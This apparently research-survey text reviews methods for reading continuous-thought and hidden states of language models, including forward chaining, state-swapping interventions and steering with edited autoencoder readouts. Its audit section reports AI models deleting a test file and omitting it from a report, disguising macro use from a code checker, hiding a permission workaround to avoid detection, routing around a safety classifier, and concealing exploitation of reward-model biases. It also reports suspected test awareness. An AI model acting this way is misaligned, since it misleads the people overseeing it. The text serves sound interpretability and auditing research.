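The search works only when a researcher already has a correct solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, *forward chaining*, builds a solution from the states alone and then tests it. It takes the integer closest to each latent state as the result of a step, then lists the ways to produce that integer from earlier results, numbers in the question and numbers near the previous state. To choose between them, it changes a number in the question and checks whether the integer changes as predicted.

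In one of their problems, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. One of the latent states in a CODI model projected to 17. This could be 22 − 5, but it could also be 5 + 22 − 10, so the researchers tried three changes for each:

| Change to the question | If the step is 22 − 5 | If the step is 5 + 22 − 10 | Integer in the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
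| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only the subtraction fits all three results. In the third test of 22 − 5, changing 22 to 21 changed the projection to 16, again as predicted. The method then found 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, and 390 is the correct answer.

The same test could show whether the 40 in Coconut's states for Carmen's problem comes from 5 × 8 or 10 + 30. If Carmen solved 9 sudokus instead of 8, the projection should change to 45 in the first case and stay at 40 in the second.

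Dilgren and Wiegreffe used 460 test problems in which all the numbers were different and each was a single token. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could build and verify a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers if each step had to pass at least one of its three tests, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three. Passing one test is weak evidence, since even 5 + 22 − 10 did so. Requiring all three is probably too strict, because a model may make a mistake on the changed question. The true share is likely between 67% and 93%.

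These are the best results of the four models. The share was up to 49 points lower for Coconut on Llama. That model's answers also settled earliest, after less than a quarter of its latent states, so there may have been fewer steps to find. The results for the two CODI models were within 8 points of each other, though one model is roughly eight times the size of the other.

Forward chaining is fairly strong evidence that the content is encoded. A trained translator could recover the changed numbers from the state and do the subtraction itself, but projection only multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. If projection gives 16 when the question calls for 22 − 6, the model must have done something equivalent to the subtraction. The answer may still not depend on that state, because the model could calculate 16 again elsewhere.

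The method did much worse on wrong answers, with the share of verified solutions up to 62 points lower than for right answers for Coconut on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps, which makes it more likely to miscalculate. But the test also assumes that the model will handle the changed question correctly, and a model that got the original wrong will often get the variations wrong too. Either way, the method is less informative about wrong answers, which an auditor would most want to understand.

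### Where CODI keeps its results

In Cywinski and colleagues' CODI model, the pattern from the team problem held across 1,000 three-step problems from 20 templates, with the first intermediate result in the third latent state and the second in the fifth. Replacing either state with an average from other problems that had the same intermediate result did no harm, but using an average from problems with a different result did.

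They also tested whether the model could answer from these intermediate results alone. When they blurred the numbers in the prompt by averaging the model's states there over many versions of the problem, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring its latent states raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Latent states from unrelated problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well. So the two intermediate results were enough for some problems, although the model normally also relies on the prompt.

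This is about as close as anyone has come to knowing what a continuous thought contains, and it could be used to test translators. A translator that reads the third state of the team problem should produce 8, and it should produce 9 if a researcher swaps in a state that contains 9. But the pattern doesn't hold in other models. In Coconut, the results for Carmen are at different positions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not find the regular alternation between storing and calculating that an earlier study reported for CODI on GPT-2. A translator would probably have to learn each model's layout separately.

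### Longer chains of steps

The problems so far need only a few steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on chains of up to 31. Each step multiplies the previous result by a new input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

For example, if the inputs are 7, 9 and 3, the first step gives 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves 14, and the second gives 14 × 3 + 1 = 43. Each step needs the result of the one before, so there is only one sensible solution to look for.

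On two-step problems, projection and simple probes could read the intermediate result, 14 in this example, at all six latent positions. The last input, 3, went straight from the question to the answer position and did not appear in the latent states. When Liang and Pan swapped states between problems, the answer depended mainly on the earliest positions. The 14 was still readable at the later positions, but changing it there had no effect on the answer.

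Both intermediate results were readable with three steps, but only the last one or two were readable with four or more. There was no sign of the earlier results in the latent states or at the positions of the question, even with 31 steps. Giving the model up to 20 latent states made no real difference.

Liang and Pan's explanation is that the model can often ignore the early steps. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders modulo 50 (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), which erases most of the information about earlier steps. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose some information. In a long chain, on average fewer than one step comes after the last such loss, so a model can do well by concentrating on the last steps.

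When the researchers divided by a prime number such as 41, no multiplier lost information and the whole history mattered. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result could no longer be read. They found the same contrast in a second task, which involved no arithmetic and let them directly control how much information each step discarded.

This is a serious problem for any translator that learns from written solutions. The written solution to a 31-step chain lists every intermediate result. A translator could learn to reproduce the list by recovering the inputs and doing the calculation itself. Every number would be correct, even though projection and probes found only the last one or two results in the model's states.

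### Recurrent-depth models

There is less evidence about looped models, and it is less encouraging. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that *Latent Chain-of-Thought*, the study that found little sign of structured steps in Huginn, also found evidence against a simpler account in which each loop gradually refines the answer. They add that the study's projections became less meaningful as the number of loops increased. Liang and Pan cite the same study as finding that different ways of probing the same model gave inconsistent results. Geiping and colleagues, who built Huginn, plotted its states over successive loops and found that they trace distinct geometric patterns. These patterns suggest that the loops do something organized, but they have no obvious translation into words.

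Zhu and colleagues are more optimistic about their Ouro models. They claim that the states between loops, when projected to words, are faithful snapshots of the model's reasoning. This is true in a limited sense. A researcher can stop a looped model after any loop and pass the state through the final layers to get the word the model would have produced at that point, without relying on a translator that could invent content.

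But such a snapshot shows the model's current answer, not how it got there. Suppose a looped model's state projects to 72 on the pencil problem after two loops and to 60 after four. An auditor would learn that the model changed its answer, which could be very useful, but not whether it had miscounted the boxes or started with a rough guess. To describe the reasoning, the snapshots would also have to include intermediate results, which the study of Huginn mostly failed to find. Ouro may well be easier to read, though, because it loops far fewer times than Huginn.

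### Why these models may be unusually easy to read

Nearly all the successful readings come from Coconut and CODI. Both learn from written solutions, so we should expect their latent reasoning to have something in common with their written reasoning.

Liang and Pan tested this directly on their 31-step problems. When they removed the part of CODI's loss that pulls its latent reasoning towards its written reasoning, the last intermediate results stayed readable. When they also stopped training the model to write solutions, those results could no longer be read from the projections. Training the model to write out the steps therefore seems to make the latent steps readable, even without a loss term that pulls the two together.

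Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their encouraging results may be an artifact of this training, and that projection may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

Grade-school math problems are also well suited to projection, because a step usually results in a single number and small numbers are single tokens. Even minor departures from this pattern can make the search fail. In a problem where 30% of a farm's watermelons are ripe, it failed because the states showed 30 but not the 100 that the written solution divides by. No single token could represent a step like "the user probably wants a refund". Trained translators would be much more useful for such steps, but researchers would also have much less to check them against.

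The failures on long chains are harder to interpret. When every step mattered, CODI's intermediate results became unreadable, but its answers also got much worse, so there may have been little successful reasoning to read. A latent-reasoning model that could solve these problems would have to carry the whole history forward in some form, and we can't tell from these experiments whether that form would be readable.

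## What interventions show

Early stopping suggested that models rarely need their continuous thoughts to solve logic puzzles. If so, even a perfect readout of those thoughts can't explain the answer. Three groups of researchers have tested more directly whether the thoughts matter, by swapping, removing or replacing them and checking whether the answer changes. Others have edited the words of the readout, turned the edited text back into numbers, and checked whether the model's behavior changes to match.

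### Swapping thoughts between questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles, using either written reasoning or five continuous thoughts in the style of Coconut. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and randomly swapped the reasoning between questions, so a question about law might get the thoughts from one about chemistry.

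| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, before and after the swap | Answers changed | Accuracy with continuous thoughts, before and after the swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

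Two of the models did no better than guessing among four options when given someone else's written reasoning, but all four models did about as well as before when given someone else's continuous thoughts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the continuous thoughts are placeholders and that the model reaches the answer without them.

That is probably close to the truth for these questions, but the comparison exaggerates the contrast. A written chain of thought often names an option, so a model given the wrong chain can copy the wrong letter. Many MMLU questions also test recall more than reasoning, and the models had learned to use continuous thoughts only on logic puzzles, so these thoughts may have contributed little to the answers.

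Their other main test is harder to interpret. They trained a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then made the smallest change to a state that would lower the probe's estimate of harmfulness. The change worked if the model then complied with a request it normally refused. On Llama 3, it worked in 50% of cases when they changed the states of the written reasoning and in 5% when they changed the continuous thoughts. On Qwen, the figures were nearly equal, at 12% and 10%. In any case, a model can decide whether to refuse from the request alone, so this test is weak evidence about whether continuous thoughts carry reasoning steps.

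Zhang and colleagues also looked for shortcuts by training a Coconut model on questions where the answer was C about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, roughly 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with 30% for a model trained on the original questions. They ran this experiment only with Coconut, so it doesn't show that continuous thoughts make a model more prone to shortcuts than written reasoning would.

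### Removing one thought at a time

Arithmetic is a fairer test because the model has intermediate results to keep. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested Coconut and CODI models of three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, each with six continuous thoughts. They set one thought to zero, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how often the final answer changed.

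On GSM8K, removing one thought changed 10% to 20% of the answers in several of the models, and sometimes more. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The larger models were less sensitive. These rates could understate how much a model relies on its thoughts, because the question and the other five thoughts may make up for the missing one.

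The effect also depended on which thought the researchers removed, and in several cases it was largest for thoughts in the middle. An auditor who translates only the last thought could therefore be reading one that hardly affects the answer.

Li, Bai and colleagues then measured how each thought affects the later ones. They removed one thought, made the model answer immediately after a later one, and measured how far the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens shifted. They did the same for models that reason in words, treating each written step as one unit. Written steps mainly affected the next step, whereas many of the strongest effects in latent reasoning skipped steps. In Coconut, they often went straight from an early thought to the last.

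This is a problem for translators trained on written solutions, which tend to present each step as following from the one before. If the model uses thought 2 directly to compute thought 6, a readout that links every step with "so" or "then" could get each result right and still misdescribe how the model combined them.

In another experiment, they chose yes/no questions that a model answered differently on different runs, and measured its support for each answer after every thought. The model seemed to settle on an answer early when they scored "yes" and "no" in the usual answer format, but both answers kept substantial support until the last thought when they fed the same thoughts into a separate prompt. A readout such as "the model is still undecided" could therefore be right by one measure and wrong by the other.

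### Replacing every thought

A thought made of zeros is unlike any the model produces, so it may change the answer by disrupting the model rather than by removing information the model needed. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) replaced all of a model's thoughts with zeros, with the average thought at each position, or with random noise of the same length as the original. In a CODI model trained on logic puzzles, zeros changed 37% of the answers, noise changed 1.4% and the average thought changed 0.4%. Testing only with zeros would have made this model appear to rely heavily on its thoughts. The rates that Li, Bai and colleagues found may be too high for the same reason, although they studied different tasks.

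Jin and colleagues repeated the replacement at many points during training. Their main experiments used Coconut on GPT-2 with three kinds of problem. The first was ProsQA, puzzles that give statements of the form "Every A is a B" and ask which of two categories something belongs to. The second was GSM8K with two answer choices, and the third was ordinary GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

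| Problems | Replacement | First test during latent training | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | Noise | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K, two options | Noise | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| GSM8K, two options | Thoughts from another question | 33.3% | 11.3% |
| GSM8K, open answer | Noise | 64.1% | 87.4% |
| GSM8K, open answer | Thoughts from another question | 88.7% | 93.2% |

By the end of training, replacing every latent thought with noise made no difference on ProsQA, but it changed nearly every answer on open math problems.

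The large numbers for open problems need some care, because a numerical answer can change in more ways than a choice between two options. The model also solved only about 36% of the open problems, so many of the changes were from one wrong answer to another. The researchers replaced six thoughts at the end of training but only two at the start, which may account for part of the rise. These thoughts still clearly affect the answer, but the experiment doesn't show what they contribute. Jin and colleagues counted how often the answer changed, not how often the changed answer matched the question the new thoughts came from.

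They also tested the puzzle models by editing the puzzles instead of the states. They changed one statement so that the other category became correct, and measured how often a model that had been right the first time switched its answer. A model that reasoned in words switched 72.5% of the time, Coconut 16.6%, CODI 3.8%, and a model trained to answer directly 0.3%. When the researchers changed a statement without affecting the correct answer, Coconut was still right 97% of the time, so the edits alone rarely caused errors.

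Over ten passes through the training data, Coconut's accuracy rose from 73% to 91% while its rate of switching fell from 70% to 28%. The rate fell most sharply just as the researchers removed the third written step from training, and when they postponed that stage, the drop also came later. A model can evidently improve at a task while it stops following the reasoning the task is meant to require.

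Jin and colleagues tried a remedy that helped a little. They trained the continuous thought that replaced each deleted step to predict the first token of the category that the step arrived at. The final rate of switching rose from 10% to 30%, and accuracy rose from 90% to 96%. Because this training uses the output matrix, it should also make the thoughts easier to read by vocabulary projection, but they did not test that.

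### Steering with an edited readout

If a readout correctly describes what a state does, then changing its words should tell us how to change the state. Natural language autoencoders make this possible because the reconstructor turns text into a state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do it in four steps:

1. Take the readout of a state h and edit the claim they want to test.
2. Run the reconstructor AR on the original text and on the edited text.
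3. Subtract one result from the other: Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original).
4. Add the difference to the state, with a strength α, and let the model continue from there:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The subtraction is useful because the reconstructor is inaccurate. Errors that affect both texts in the same way cancel out, and the rest of the original state is unchanged.

In their best-known example, Claude Opus 4.6 gets the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and ends the next line with "rabbit". The readout at the line break, before the model starts the second line, already mentions a rabbit many times. The researchers changed every "rabbit" in the readout to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and steered the model at that position only. At steering strengths of 0.5 or more, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common rhymes were "mouse" and "house".

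The edit worked only about half the time, though, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". A more direct version, replacing the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited text, had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The failure on Opus may therefore mean that the autoencoder read the wrong layer, that the plan was spread over several positions, or that the rebuilt state was too inaccurate.

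The edited text in the rhyme test repeats the word "mouse", so the resulting direction might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not the original state contained a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though it appeared in the readouts. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five readouts, averaged the resulting directions and steered with the average at a single position in the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did without steering, and more often than it did with a random vector.

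This is better evidence, because the edit doesn't name the answer the model should give. But the setup is fragile. Small changes to the prompt or the reward size affected whether Opus gave even numbers in the first place, and the researchers could not reproduce the behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

Edited readouts can also change how a model reasons over a long stretch of text. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) worked with Qwen3-1.7B, which often interrupts its written solutions to check them. The autoencoder's readouts end with a prediction of what comes next. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to write something like "Wait", Vitenko replaced that prediction with a sentence about continuing the derivation, then averaged the 35 differences into one direction. Adding this direction at paragraph breaks shortened the model's output on GSM8K by 45.8% and lowered accuracy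 by 0.8 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points.

The steering clearly works, but it is weak evidence that the readouts are accurate. Vitenko put the same replacement sentence into all 35, so the steering direction may depend more on that sentence than on anything the verbalizer read from the states. Vitenko acknowledges this and did not test whether handwritten texts would work as well. The autoencoder also reconstructed states from written reasoning poorly, with an FVE of 0.30 compared with 0.63 on web pages and chats. The published example of a readout quotes a sentence that does not appear in the solution.

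The effects also did not always match the wording of the readouts. Reversing the direction made the model express more doubt, as expected, but a direction that Vitenko built by writing doubt into the readouts did not.

### Vectors from other problems

In the tests of the open autoencoders on competition math, researchers also tried to correct mistakes by editing readouts. Their best case was the problem where Gemma answered 561 instead of 6, apparently because its latent reasoning was about Carmichael numbers. They replaced the readout's phrases about pseudoprimes with phrases about powers of two with composite neighbors. They then steered Gemma with the difference between the two versions, and it answered 6.

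One corrected answer is not enough to confirm that a readout is accurate. In this case, the readout named a mistake, the researchers removed it, and the model got the problem right. The researchers then tried the method on 65 wrong answers that looked like good candidates, mostly because the readout mentioned something clearly irrelevant that was easy to edit out. The edited readouts corrected 11 of the 65. When they instead steered each problem with a vector made for another randomly chosen problem in the set, they corrected 10.

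So a vector about the wrong mistake worked almost as well as a vector about the right one. Even the 561 problem came out right 17% of the time with vectors from other problems. The vectors mostly pointed in different directions, which makes it unlikely that they all shared some general "fix the mistake" component. A simpler explanation is that Gemma was not firmly committed to its wrong answers, and a push in many different directions was enough to dislodge them. The correct answer was sometimes the next most likely one. (Llama was harder to correct. Pushes could change its answer, but not to the right one.)

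With only 65 problems, the comparison can't rule out a modest advantage for the matching vectors, perhaps ten percentage points. But nearly as many corrections happened with readouts unrelated to the problem as with matching ones. Without this control, a reader would have credited the matching readouts with all 11 of their corrections.

Researchers more often compare a steering vector with random ones. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models between languages, notes that any large enough push may change a model's output by moving its state somewhere unusual. The paper therefore scales random vectors to the same length as the real one and checks whether they have the same effect. This test is useful but fairly easy to pass. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so a random vector has almost no component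 along any given direction that the model uses. A vector from another problem, made with the same verbalizer, reconstructor and kind of edit, probably moves the state in directions that matter to the model and differs mainly in subject.

The control matters more when the model could easily have produced the new output anyway. This is less of a problem for the rhyme experiment, because a vector about an unrelated topic would hardly ever make Opus rhyme with "mouse". It is more of a problem for the reward experiment, because the user asked for an odd number and Opus always gave one when there was no reward formula. Almost anything that weakened the formula's effect could have produced more odd numbers. The edit did have a larger effect than a random vector, but an unrelated edit to the same readouts would be a better comparison.

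### Influential states and wrong explanations

Even if an intervention shows that a state contains a piece of information and that the model uses it, the text describing the state may still be wrong, as the experiments of Ananthula and Kumarappan show.

One study trained models to write an explanation followed by a short formal claim, such as the running time of a program. During training, a simple classifier had to predict the correct claim from the average of the model's states over the explanation, and its errors counted towards the model's loss. This forces those states to carry information about the correct claim.

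In a synthetic task, the information also influenced what the model claimed. When the researchers replaced the states behind one explanation with those from another, the model's claim changed in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model trained without the classifier. In the task about code, the states again carried the right information, but the explanations were badly wrong. One model correctly labelled a sorting program's running time as proportional to n², but its explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", with a running time proportional to n. In one set of runs, about 18% of the explanations gave the right running time, while guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time.

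The evidence comes from two separate tasks, because the researchers did not swap states in the code models. The explanations were also poor partly because the training data deliberately paired programs with explanations of other programs. The researchers tried to overcome this by increasing the weight of the classifier's errors by up to 10,000 times, but the explanations did not improve. The classifier's loss affects the states but does not directly influence which words the model writes.

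A patching experiment can establish that a latent thought holds the number 8 and that the answer depends on it. If the readout is "3 plus 5 makes 8", the experiment supports only the 8. The claim that the model added 3 and 5 needs a separate test.

### Testing a readout on two short sums

The procedure below combines these studies' methods into a possible test for a translator of continuous thoughts. No published study appears to have run all of it.

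The closest experiment to a test of readouts is one by Liang and Pan, though it would need a translator added to become one. They swapped states in a CODI model between pairs of two-step problems that had different intermediate results but the same last input. The new state then implies one particular answer, so a researcher can check whether the model gives that answer, rather than only whether its answer changes. The swaps changed the answer mainly when made at the earliest positions.

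Suppose a model solves two arithmetic problems in continuous thoughts. In the first, it has to add 3 and 4 to get 7, then double that to get 14. In the second, it has to add 5 and 6 to get 11, then double that to get 22. A translator reads the thought that seems to hold the result of the addition.

1. Check that the model uses the thought. In the first sum, replace it with the average thought from many sums. If the answer is still 14, the model doesn't need this thought, and a readout of it can't explain the answer. Then try a thought from a sum that begins with 2 + 5, which also makes 7. The answer should stay at 14, and if it doesn't, the replacement is probably disrupting the model.
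2. Keep the prompt of the first sum and insert the thought from the second. Let the model compute its remaining thoughts and its answer.
3. Translate the inserted thought and the ones after it, and compare the readout with the answer.
4. Repeat the test with thoughts from sums that the model gets wrong.
5. Repeat it with random vectors of the same length and with thoughts from unrelated problems, and count how often these produce the predicted answer by accident.

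In the third step, the translator must also receive whatever it normally gets, such as the question or the other thoughts. If it receives only the inserted thought, its readout will be the same as in the second sum, whatever the model now does. The possible outcomes are as follows:

| Readout gives | Model answers | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 | The thought carries 11, the model uses it, and the readout reflects it |
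| 11 | 14 | The readout may be right about the thought, but the model got its answer another way, perhaps by redoing the sum from the prompt |
| 7 | 22 | The model used the inserted thought, and the translator worked from the question instead |
| 7 | 14 | Neither followed the thought, so it probably holds little that matters here |
| Anything | Neither 14 nor 22 | The swap disrupted the calculation, and this case shows nothing about the readout |

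The first outcome is the best one, but input inversion could still explain it. The thought from the second sum may still contain the 5 and the 6, and the translator could have added them itself. This is why the procedure needs cases where the model answers incorrectly. Suppose the model gets the second sum wrong and answers 24. It may have added 5 and 6 to get 12, or got 11 and doubled it incorrectly.

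Inserting the thought into the first sum helps tell these apart. If the model answers 24, the thought probably encodes 12. A readout of "12" would be strong evidence that the translator reads the model's own result, while "11" would suggest that the translator did the addition itself. If the model answers 22, the thought probably encodes the correct 11 and the mistake came later, so "11" would be the right readout. A test that counts a readout of the correct sum as a failure whenever the model's original answer was wrong would misjudge this case.

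The controls in the fifth step show how much of the success is due to chance. If thoughts from the second sum produce 22 in 70% of trials and thoughts from unrelated problems do so in 5%, the content of the thought accounts for most of the effect. If the figures are 17% and 15%, roughly those found for the edited readouts, the content accounts for very little. A researcher could run the same comparison with an autoencoder by changing "11" to "12" in the readout and checking whether the answer becomes 24 more often than after an unrelated edit.

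A faithful translator could still fail parts of this test. Some models keep a second copy of a result or can recalculate it from the prompt, so the answer may not follow the inserted thought even when the model would normally have used it. The researcher would then have to blur the numbers in the prompt as well, as Cywinski and colleagues did. Passing also supports only the content that the swap changed. If the readout is "5 plus 6 makes 11", a swap can support the 11, but checking that the model got it by adding 5 and 6 requires a method like forward chaining, which changes the numbers in the question one at a time.

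## Readouts in audits of deployed models

The test on two short sums works only when the researcher already knows the task's intermediate results. An auditor of a production model usually has only a strange transcript and a few guesses about its cause. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in such audits, and its most detailed accounts cover two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Both models reason in words, so the autoencoders always translated ordinary hidden states.

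### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room and that they were drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. In the system card for Opus 4.6 (the test report published with the model), Anthropic reports that Russian appeared in the readouts before the user mentioned vodka, the apparent cue. At the word "next", the readout was "the text opens with Russian".

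That is literally false, since the message was in English, but the theme was useful. The state at "next" can't contain information about later words, so the translator didn't get "Russian" from the vodka. The translator might have supplied the idea itself, because Anthropic had trained it from an early version of Opus 4.6, which may have had the same odd association. However, a sparse-autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next", and sparse autoencoders don't involve a translator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne".

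In five transcripts, the model switched to a different language each time. The readouts mentioned that language long before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found training examples that fit this description.

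This is the best confirmation in any of the case studies, because the readouts led to a prediction about the training data that could easily have been wrong. An even better test would be to retrain the model without those examples and check whether the switching stops. Readouts also helped trace a second oddity to the training data. Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to a math problem although its written working kept giving 24.

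### A misreported tool result

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

One readout just after that number was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Features for deception were also active there. An auditor with only this evidence would probably conclude that the model had planned to lie.

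The researchers also computed an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. It showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. An "ends in 91" feature from the question then outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The readouts mentioned deception only after the model had answered, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy afterwards. When they had the model write the user's next message, it wrote things like "hmm, are you sure?", which fits this explanation.

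The two published accounts present the evidence in different orders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with the readouts and use the graph to check them. The earlier system card takes the innocent explanation from the graph, then uses the readouts to support the claim that the model noticed its error afterwards. If the investigation followed the system card's order, the readouts did not predict the graph's result. The lack of earlier readouts about deception is only weak evidence that the model didn't plan to deceive, because a verbalizer can leave things out.

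### Readouts about a grader

One of Mythos Preview's training tasks ruled out macros, Python and scripts. The model still wrote a script that used macros, with an unused variable, No_macro_used, set to True at the top. It wrote nothing about being graded, but Anthropic's system card for the model reports readouts that included a description of the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and guesses about what a grader would check.

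In a second task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and left this out of its final report. About 10% of the tokens had readouts that referred to a grader, including some about a possible penalty for the deletion.

These readings have less support than the one about Russian. In the second task, some features suggested that the model registered that it was breaking a rule, but no feature matched the readouts about a grader. Anthropic trusts these readouts mainly because there are so many of them, and suspects that its sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. It did not test whether thoughts about a grader affected what the model did in either task. (In a toy setting with Opus 4.6, steering with edited readouts about a reward did change the model's answers.)

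A translator could also have inferred this from the text. According to the second task's prompt, most of the reward came from passing the tests. Anyone who saw No_macro_used=True above a script full of macros would suspect an attempt to fool a checker. Asking a language model to comment on the same transcripts, without giving it the states, would help show how much the readouts add.

A third transcript is more informative because a readout contradicted the model's stated reason for its action. The model had found a way around its file permissions and designed the workaround to delete itself after running. The model wrote in a comment that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean, but a readout described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Features related to strategic manipulation were active at the same point.

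The two tools don't always agree. When a safety classifier blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, the model planned to leave a place where the user could add it. Features for evasion and policy violations became active, but according to one readout "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern". Anthropic interprets this as the model representing the evasion without considering it wrong. That may be right, but comparing the tools is not a very strict test if researchers can reconcile a disagreement with their interpretation as easily as an agreement.

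### Measuring suspicion of a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In one of Anthropic's simulations, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but a readout included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

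To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's state at 50 random positions within its responses in each transcript. Another model then judged whether each readout referred to a test, and a single readout that did was enough to flag the transcript. This judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 readouts they graded by hand. The judge could therefore interpret the readouts, but the readouts themselves may still have been false.

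They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive behavior while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

Nobody can observe what the model really believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the model's suspicion should have changed:

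| Comparison or change | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with real use | Over 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for internal coding sessions and under 1% for ordinary chats |
| Steering the model towards or away from test awareness | Rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences small enough to be noise |

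All three results matched the predictions, but the first and third have an obvious alternative explanation. A verbalizer that recovered part of the prompt and recognized a test on its own would also flag more evaluations than real conversations, and would flag fewer evaluations after the prompts became more realistic. Some readouts named SWE-bench, which the verbalizer could have recognized from the task's format.

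Steering is better evidence because it changes the model's states while the prompt stays the same, so the readouts must depend on those states or on the text the steered model writes. Steering the states while holding that text fixed would separate the two possibilities.

The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly or how often the model suspected a test. If each readout independently has a probability p of being flagged, the probability of flagging a transcript is

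1 − (1 − p)^50

The formula gives only a rough estimate, because readouts from the same transcript are not independent. By that estimate, flagging 0.6% of readouts would flag 26% of transcripts, and flagging 0.08% would flag 4%. The 4% for coding sessions comes from two of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so a result slightly above 5% means little.

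The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, the readouts flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did. Sampling is part of the reason, since 50 random positions will miss a remark about a test about 60% of the time if the remark takes up 1% of the response. But even the readouts from tokens right next to such remarks did not mention a test, and sampling can't explain that. Readouts that show no suspicion are therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

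For Mythos Preview, Anthropic read out the model's states at the colon just before each reply. It found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of turns in its automated audits, compared with about 0.3% of turns in internal coding sessions. Most of the signs in the audits appeared only in the readouts. A linear probe for test awareness correlated only weakly with the readouts, so at least one of the two is a poor measure. Test awareness is worth measuring because suppressing directions related to it moderately increased misbehavior in an earlier version of the model, though that experiment used steering vectors rather than readouts.

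### Finding a hidden objective

An auditing exercise provides a firmer test, because the researchers know the right answer. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to seek high scores from *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

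The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the target and use various tools. To win, it had to find the root cause of the target's odd behaviors, not just list them, and show that the target knew it was exploiting known biases. When the auditor had no access to the target's training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with readouts and less than 3% without them, even if it had other interpretability tools.

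In a typical win, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, translated states from across the response, and found readouts that linked the chocolate to "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders had features for individual biases but none for reward-model bias in general. They did not reliably help in any version of the exercise. Readouts also raised the win rate when the auditor could search all the training data, but not when it could search only the pretraining text, because a search for "reward model" quickly found the fictional study.

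The readouts helped the auditor connect the odd behaviors it found, but did not noticeably increase the number it found. The auditor still failed in at least 85% of the runs without training data.

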